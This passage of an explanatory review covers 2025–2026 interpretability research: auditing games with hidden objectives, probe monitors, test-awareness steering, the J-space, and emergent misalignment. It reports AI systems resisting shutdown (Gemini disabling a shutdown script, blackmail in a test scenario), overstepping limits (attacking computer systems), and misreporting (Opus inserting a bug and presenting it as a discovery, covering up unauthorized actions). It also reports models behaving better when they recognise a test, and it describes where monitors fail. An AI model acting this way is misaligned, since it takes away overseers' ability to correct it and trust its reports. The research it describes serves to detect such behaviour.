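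To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on colons at the end of lines had a weaker effect. They describe both results as preliminary.

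*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that people can explain a substantial share of the non-zero weights one by one in sparse models, but not in the dense models used for comparison. The same procedure could work on dense models if researchers first found a way to divide their weights into readable parts. Parameter decomposition aims to do this, but it has so far been applied in full to only one small language model.

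## Auditing and monitoring models by their internals, 2025 and 2026

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can explain all of its weights. To decide, they mainly need to know whether the model has tendencies they would want to correct, and a partial view of its internals might be enough to reveal them. From 2025, researchers increasingly judged interpretability tools by whether they could find such flaws.

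### Four teams look for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a flaw, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders that companies use in training chatbots. Three of four teams identified this objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. The successful teams used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

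The game shows that access helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the weights and how much from the data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call it great work but note that the training data included some obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which Nanda and colleagues doubt would work on a real case. A model that had picked up a bad objective by accident would probably not have training documents describing that objective.

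### Comparing tools on 56 models

One game with one model can't show which tools are best, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 flawed models for *AuditBench* and gave the same investigator a different tool each time. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for each of 14 habits, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The four versions combine two ways of teaching the habit, through examples or through documents describing it, with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

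The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the flawed model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each flawed model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations with a correct guess |
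|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the agent has begun, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. They helped because a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

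Tools that use internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their habit from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples. SAEs were of little use on any type of model. The best internal tools were a steering direction derived from confessions and "activation oracles", which are language models that describe another model's activations in words.

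These results partly reflect how the researchers set up the tools. They applied the SAEs and activation oracles to activations from 50 general prompts, where a habit that appears only in special situations may not show up. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion. A better investigator might therefore do more with the same tools.

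The ranking also depends on how a model acquired its habit. Plain text continuation with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of investigations of one group of models trained on documents, but its advantage was much smaller on models trained on examples. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know which of these cases, if either, it resembles. The benchmark is still good evidence that looking inside a model doesn't automatically give an auditor an advantage.

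### Probes as monitors

After releasing a model, a developer may want to check every conversation, which requires a method that uses little computation. Probes add little because the model has already computed the activations they take as input. In a model with 70 billion weights and activation vectors of 8,000 entries, each token requires roughly 70 billion multiplications, and a probe on one layer adds 8,000, or about one for every nine million. Having a second large model read the conversation could take as much computation as running the first.

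Linear probes are simple, which is an advantage in a monitor. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique". Probes had already beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues count using probes to guard against misuse among the useful applications of model internals, even though a probe explains very little about the model.

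Serious misuse is rare, which makes monitoring harder than a benchmark score suggests. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Blocking every flagged conversation would annoy many innocent users, but a developer could send the flagged 1% to a slower, more accurate check.

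How well a probe works also depends on what its labels represent. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that a lie detector trained on cases where a model openly announces a lie may score perfectly on similar cases and still fail on strategic deception. Developers have many clear examples of requests for dangerous information but few confirmed examples of a model deceiving them on its own initiative, so a good result from a probe for dangerous requests is weak evidence that a probe for deception will work.

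### Does the model behave well because it recognises a test?

Steering became part of a release decision in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) had unexpectedly fallen to 0% on the company's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so the result might not have applied to ordinary use.

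Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple direction, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

The 8% comes from artificial tests, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave with real users. The direction might also have contained concepts connected with misbehaviour, in which case the steering could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. Still, the experiment shows that Anthropic could not take the original 0% at face value.

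### How researchers find the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a newer method, developed at Anthropic, that lets researchers see which concepts are active before they decide what to steer. For every token in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to write that token, immediately or later.

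An older tool, the logit lens, takes the residual stream in the middle of a model and applies the weights that normally turn the final vector into scores for the next token. This works badly in early layers, because the model doesn't use the same directions for the same things there. The new tool, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, which here shows how a small change to each entry of the vector at one layer would change each entry of the final vector:

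J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The researchers average over positions and over 1,000 prompts. A single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with whatever it happens to be doing with the concept in that text. They then read an activation vector like this:

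token scores = W_U × norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

W_U stands for the model's own output weights, and norm is its usual rescaling step. Sorting the scores gives a list of words. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) changes nothing.

Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a typical position. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the vectors that can be built from such a small set. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so the lens leaves out most of what the activations contain.

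The researchers also use the directions to swap one concept for another. In an invented example, "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has the direction (0, 1, 0), and the activations are (5, 1, 7). Swapping the two concepts gives (1, 5, 7). The third entry, which could contain anything else the model represents, is unchanged. Real directions overlap, so a program first has to calculate how much of each one the activations contain.

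### What happened when they changed it

When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

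Any direction representing spiders might have produced these results. To check, Gurnee and colleagues found each intermediate concept by a different method, averaging activations over several prompts that implied it, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space carried only about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented the remainder from influencing the J-space.

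This is the strongest evidence that the J-space has a special role. The team chose the directions for their effect on the model's output, so its experiments on the model's descriptions of its own activations are less surprising. The definition doesn't guarantee that the same directions also carry the intermediate steps of a calculation.

Other tasks hardly use the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the passage's language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it must also have represented the language somewhere else.

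They also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across many layers. Accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, and the model translated and summarised worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its performance on multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment hardly changed. Anthropic's summary for general readers somewhat overstates the effect on this mixed set of tasks by calling it a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions".

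In another experiment, the team trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, which the training had not directly covered. Words such as "honest" and "ethical" now appeared in the J-space during these conversations, and removing them reversed most of the improvement. This suggests that training a model on what it would say if asked to reflect can also change how it behaves when no one asks.

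### The comparison with a global workspace

Global workspace theory is a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that they can all access. This space holds only a little information at a time. Once information is there, people can report it, keep it in mind and use it for new purposes.

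Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space serves many of the same functions. Besides the experiments on reporting and reasoning, they found that its capacity is limited. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six showed up in the lens at any one point, however long the list was. Later layers also amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, as expected if many parts of the model read from them.

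They do not claim that a language model has the brain's architecture. The theory describes separate processors that compete for access and exchange signals in loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token and has no obviously separate processors. They also take no position on whether a model has subjective experience, and the theory's link between a workspace and experience is disputed even for humans.

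When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space in one experiment, the model used much more mechanical language to describe both its own supposed experience and the feelings of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid descriptions of experience in general, which a model could produce whether or not it has any experience of its own. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

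Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say they discussed the work with Lindsey while Anthropic's report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Those discussions probably improved the report, but they make the commentary less like an independent review.

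The useful claim for auditors is that a short list of words can reveal intermediate steps that a model doesn't write down. Auditors can test this without settling any question about consciousness, and it matters little to them whether "workspace" is the right word.

### Reading the J-space in an audit

Gurnee and colleagues returned to test awareness with a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

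In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the J-space directions for words like "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

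This intervention is more transparent than subtracting a single direction for test awareness, because anyone can read the list of removed words. The earlier doubt partly remains, since a direction labelled "fake" may also influence other things. The numbers are also small. Even if the unaltered model attempted blackmail in 1% of such runs, 180 runs would include no attempt about one time in six.

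In other audits, the lens showed what a model was doing when its text did not. Opus 4.6, a larger Claude model, had to find a bug in some code, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it started to write about adding the bug. In a different test, Opus 4.5 ignored invented search results about Anthropic without explaining why. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model took the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

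"Fake" referred to a test in the first case, the model's own deception in the second, and someone else's deception in the third. The lens lists concepts but not how they relate, so an auditor has to infer that from the context and can get it wrong. An automatic alarm for the word "fake" would go off both when a model is planning a fraud and when it has just spotted one.

The lens also finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express in a single token, though the team is working on extensions. More seriously, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned behaviour passes through the J-space. The model could write Spanish without it, and well-practised misaligned behaviour might also bypass it. Finding nothing suspicious is therefore not good evidence that a model is safe, although finding "panic" or "manipulation" in the lens is a good reason to investigate.

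### Why DeepMind changed its strategy

These audits use simple directions and word lists, and none requires a complete account of the model. Nanda had already concluded that the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead, according to Wiblin's introduction to their 2025 interview. In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

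*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives two main reasons. One is that AI models have changed. Researchers had predicted for years that models would recognise tests and behave differently in them, but saw little of this before 2025. They can now study such problems in real models instead of preparing for them in theory.

The other reason is the field's own record, since Nanda, Engels and colleagues argue that its practical successes came from useful but very incomplete understanding. They think a network contains some readable structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Researchers have made progress on understanding the readable structure but very little on the rules of thumb.

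The team blames its slow progress partly on how it measured progress. In 2024 it spent much of its time making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant for understanding a model. The team learned much more when it tried to use SAEs for particular tasks, and most of those attempts failed.

It now recommends that every project have a "proxy task", a test that researchers can run on today's models and that would show progress towards the real goal. It also advises researchers to try the simplest method first, even if that method doesn't look inside the model. Curiosity can still guide a project, but the team sets a time limit, often two weeks, after which the researchers must check whether they have found anything that passes a test.

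In the team's favourite example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a series of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought, without examining its internals, and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Outside researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

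### The case for full reverse engineering

Some people objected to the announcement because they thought DeepMind was giving up too early. One reader replied that nobody could have predicted the use of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, and that researchers who accept only plans with a clear benefit within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A third welcomed the change and thought the older approach's failure had been foreseeable.

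The team concedes much of the first objection. Its members disagree about how much open-ended research the field needs, but they agree that some should continue. They argue only that the field currently does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. They also admit that it is hard to tell whether too many people work on complete reverse engineering.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on internals takes a lot of resources. If researchers compare it with less demanding methods that use only a model's outputs, the work that survives will be whatever scores well on the chosen measure, whether or not it explains anything. Tools that translate activations into written explanations could then fail because nobody can trace which part of the activations produced an explanation, and because the tools may describe thoughts the model never had.

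*AuditBench* shows how this could happen. A funder who looked only at its success rates would stop supporting SAEs and pay for more generated prompts, without learning why the flawed models behave as they do. But the critics need some way to tell understanding from a convincing story, which proved hard with saliency maps. DeepMind's rule allows for this, since a proxy task can be as simple as predicting an intervention's effect and then checking the prediction.

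The time limits are harder to defend. The curve detector study took months instead of the planned week, and Cammarata spent many more months on neurons before he published his claim that most of them are readable. He now thinks the outlook for the field "may be far better than I'd feared". Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but doubts that it means interpretability will soon be solved. If Cammarata's claim holds up, it will have come from long, open-ended study, which a two-week check would tend to discourage.

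### Anthropic follows, with different reasons

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic announced a similar change. Its interpretability team had long worked towards explaining models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at levels of description other than that of their smallest parts.

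DeepMind had argued mainly from what the older approach failed to deliver, while Lindsey puts more weight on what Anthropic now needs. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and the company had to find out why and explain it to the public. Such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal.

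The two teams also work differently. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. His team prefers to take a strange behaviour and try many tools until it understands what is happening. Nanda's team thinks this approach works unusually well for Lindsey's team but would not recommend it to most researchers. Anthropic also kept basic research on how models think and generalise among its priorities.

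The new time frame fits poorly with Amodei's goal of detecting most problems in models by 2027 if that goal requires the complete understanding his company once hoped for. Partial tools might be enough to meet it, but the audits so far have not established that.

### Internals or the chain of thought

Developers can also read what a model writes before it answers. This chain of thought consists of whole sentences, so it can show how concepts relate, which the J-lens can't. Reading it solved the Gemini case, and in 71% of runs of the blackmail scenario it showed that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a test. When a model writes out its reasoning, an auditor has little reason to start with a more complicated method.

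In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported signs that monitoring models by reading their written reasoning was becoming less reliable. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model can solve a problem without writing out the steps, an observer who reads only its text learns less about how it did so, but neither finding shows that these models conceal anything.

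The J-space experiments give a reason to expect internal tools to help in these cases. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at maths problems if it had to answer immediately, but its performance dropped less if it could write out the steps. A model seems to either write an intermediate result down or keep it in its activations, where the lens may find it. If so, less written reasoning would leave more for the lens to detect, except for steps so automatic that they appear in neither the text nor the lens's output.

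Using both methods could also catch problems that one alone would miss. Suppose a reader of the chain of thought misses 20% of serious problems and an internal monitor misses 30%. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 6%, but if the monitor fails in every case where the reader does, they still miss 20%. The benefit depends on how much the failures overlap, which developers can't measure well until they have more confirmed cases of real misbehaviour to test both methods on.

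## Why explanations of large models remain incomplete

Confirmed cases of real misbehaviour are scarce, so some researchers produce misbehaviour on purpose and look for its cause. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a short extra round of training on a narrow set of answers to programming requests, in which the code had security flaws. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way can produce claims that humans should be enslaved, in conversations unrelated to code.

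Researchers have the versions of the model from before and after the change and know exactly which examples they added, so if they can fully explain any behaviour of a large model, it should be this one.

### Ten features behind a hostile model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first found that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as training it on insecure code. When someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

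They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer and compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions:

change in feature i = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

The researchers picked 1,000 features that had become more active, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character without rules. Several of the others activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

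Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment.

The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, some of them nasty. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the new examples more likely, which reduces the training error, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Results from OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing, give some support for this. After the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

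### What the personas leave open

This explains how hostility could spread from code to conversation, but not why training had that effect. The model could also have reduced the error by learning to write insecure code and nothing else. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment, which raises the question of why it is easier. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to answer that by extracting persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so that the directions can count as a pre-existing cause.

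A feature that can make a model hostile may also not be what caused the hostility in the first place. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for such features on four open models. Steering with one feature made 62% of a model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But only a fifth of their hand-picked features worked, and how much a feature had grown during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model. In two of the models, the feature that best caused misalignment did not consistently remove it from models trained on different kinds of bad advice.

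In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found three attention heads that ranked among the top five in every version. When they replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. The test used nine prompts, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the medical effect comes from other parts of the model.

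*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona account. The researchers recorded the original model's activations on 822 prompts and measured how far each prompt was from the average of the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models they only told to act evil did not show this pattern consistently. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also predicted a model's alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

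Li's team found that misalignment directions don't always transfer between models either. In a model trained on bad medical data, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing a direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil character in every conversation. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which fine-tuning strengthens persona features mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. A prompt's distance from the training data would then predict whether harm appears, and the persona features would describe the kind of harm.

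A third possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a good way to test this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its answers in other roles. If the assistant still turned hostile while the other characters stayed distinct, the damage could not be necessary to explain the hostility.

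### Several explanations that all pass

Even if researchers agreed on one account of emergent misalignment, others might fit the same evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how bad this problem can get in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, including:

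(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both methods give the right output for every input, but through different intermediate steps. If A and B are both 1, the first method has a step that detects this, while both intermediate steps of the second give 0.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and swapped activations to test whether any neurons behaved like the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

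Larger networks had more explanations. The circuit search found a median of 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A more complex task should rule out more wrong explanations, but perhaps not enough. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

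Two networks that behave identically can work differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that all perfectly tracked whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different entities but make identical predictions. Competing explanations of a network are just as harmless if they agree on the effects of anything anyone might do with it, but the differences matter when one explanation implies that removing an attention head will make the model safe and another implies that it won't.

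Some of the variety may be superficial, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons changed from one example of a task to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay stable when the examples change slightly. That would help, but a stable circuit can still be wrong. It would be more convincing if two teams using different methods correctly predicted the result of an intervention that neither had tried.

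### No answer key

Méloux's team had a list of every algorithm that could compute XOR. Nobody has such a list for a large model, so researchers can't check an explanation against a known answer. They test their methods on small networks with known circuits or on large models with planted flaws, and hope the results hold for other models.

Emergent misalignment is a planted flaw, and OpenAI's team admits that it was fairly easy to investigate. The researchers already knew the behaviour, could grade it automatically, and could compare the model with a copy from just before a brief fine-tuning. To make the search more realistic, they repeated the first step without the test questions, using only activations on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activations had grown most. The experiment did not test whether an auditor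 could pick them out of that hundred without knowing what to look for.

The behaviour itself can be hard to measure. Li's team used an AI judge whose harm scores correlated at only 0.60 with human scores. OpenAI's researchers reported that fewer than 150 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments, but traced it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. With the lengths evened out, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and aligned again. Any mechanism proposed for the original fast recovery would therefore have accounted for an accident of the data.

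*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tries to clarify what needs explaining by scoring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and comparing each harmful dataset with a harmless one. Even with better measurements, researchers still lack a known correct explanation to check their own against. The most useful evidence would be an accidental flaw that researchers found in a model's internals and only then confirmed in its behaviour or training records.

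### Right on average, wrong on the input that matters

Most scores for explanations are averages. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts what a model does in 99.9% of a million conversations. It is wrong about 1,000 of them. If the model behaves dangerously in 100 conversations, all 100 could be among those 1,000.

Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of eight questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. Depending on the tokens, the average harm score of a model's answers to the same question varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. Distance from the training data, which had been a good predictor across different prompts, barely predicted these differences, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12.

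The team then fitted a new direction to the harm scores from the earlier prompts. Its correlation with harm was between 0.53 and 0.75 for the added tokens, and between 0.33 and 0.42 for paraphrased questions. This is progress because it shows that the variation isn't simply random, but the direction isn't reliable enough to show that an individual prompt is safe.

A harder test is to search for inputs or interventions on which an explanation fails. Goodfire did this with the parts of its small language model, and longer searches found much worse failures. Passing this test would be more valuable than another small gain in average faithfulness, and a mathematical limit on the explanation's error would be better still.

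### A decision spread over thousands of steps

An attribution graph explains why a model chose one token, but a model that reasons at length writes thousands of tokens before it acts. If it uses tools, it also reads search results or program output and adjusts what it does next. Each step depends on the text from earlier steps, and most tokens are chosen partly at random.

Small errors add up in such a chain. If an explanation has a 99.9% chance of being right about each step, and the errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all 5,000 steps is less than 1%. Many errors would not affect the final decision, but researchers would have to know which steps matter to ignore the rest.

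Researchers can look for a model's intermediate steps in its written reasoning. OpenAI's team found a "bad boy" persona by reading that reasoning. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) suggests that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps, though he adds that this can fail in many ways. A reader of the essay thought it reasonably likely that future models will reason in a form that people cannot read.

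Nanda also proposes editing the chain of thought, for example so that the model continues as if it had concluded that it is not being tested. Such edits could also identify decisive steps. If changing one sentence in a long record reversed the final action, and changing hundreds of others did not, researchers could focus their detailed methods on that sentence. They would then need to show that this approach works when the decisive information came from a tool.

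### From training text to a persona

A developer can find a toxic persona feature without learning which training data produced it. Vetter and colleagues looked for likely sources by ranking a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic commentary. The companies had not published the models' training data, so the researchers used an open collection instead.

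To test the link, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. But when they rewrote the human-written documents for three of the features as questions and answers, training on these did not produce coherent misalignment. In the best case, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent.

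An AI model then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training Google's Gemma 3 on these made 10.4% of its answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Training it on questions and answers inspired by random documents made 4.0% misaligned. The subject matter therefore contributes, but so does either the format or something about text written by AI models. Testing human-written questions and answers on the same subjects could separate the effect of the format from that of AI-written text.

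People can't always recognise harmful data by reading it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned.

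All this evidence concerns features that already existed. To find out where they came from, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their original training data included the suspected documents, then check whether the model trained without them lacked both the feature and the tendency to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues say they could not afford to do this.

### Can a complex system have a short explanation?

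Some critics think these gaps will never close. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and produce behaviour that no part has alone. Scientists study other complex systems at a higher level: meteorologists forecast the weather without following molecules, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing each neuron.

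They also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie. The model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture everything the model does, the model could presumably be far smaller.

The compression argument is sound for a complete explanation, but most practical questions are narrower. The account of how a network adds numbers as angles fits on a page, and ten of 2.1 million features were enough to steer GPT-4o into and out of misalignment. Neither result would let anyone rebuild a large language model. But Li's experiment supports the point about unusual cases, because a summary that worked across ordinary prompts failed on random tokens.

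The comparison with weather supports choosing a suitable level of detail more than it supports giving up. Forecasters calculate how air moves using pressure and temperature instead of individual molecules. Interpretability researchers have likewise moved from neurons towards features and directions. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a similar approach called representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks's own group works on it, so he has a stake in the comparison. If researchers test such a pattern by intervening on it, their work also meets the narrow definition of "mechanistic", and the dispute is mostly about how much detail to seek.

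The two critics also call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent". They cite DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs and a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which produced an explanation that worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite saliency maps, which are not mechanistic in the narrow sense. Their verdict was harsh in May 2025 and looks too harsh now, because the work on persona features and the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came later. But both successes used simple directions, and neither came close to a complete account.

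Researchers could make the disagreement more measurable by plotting an explanation's accuracy on rare inputs against its length. If accuracy levelled off no matter how much detail they added, or if the explanation had to be nearly as large as the model to be accurate, the critics would be right about the cases that matter most.

### Why Nanda doubts that interpretability can rule out deception

An incomplete explanation could do the most harm when a model is deceptive. A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI could say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Nanda once believed this, but in the same 2025 essay, which he wrote partly in response to Amodei, he objects that its proponents rightly see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability.

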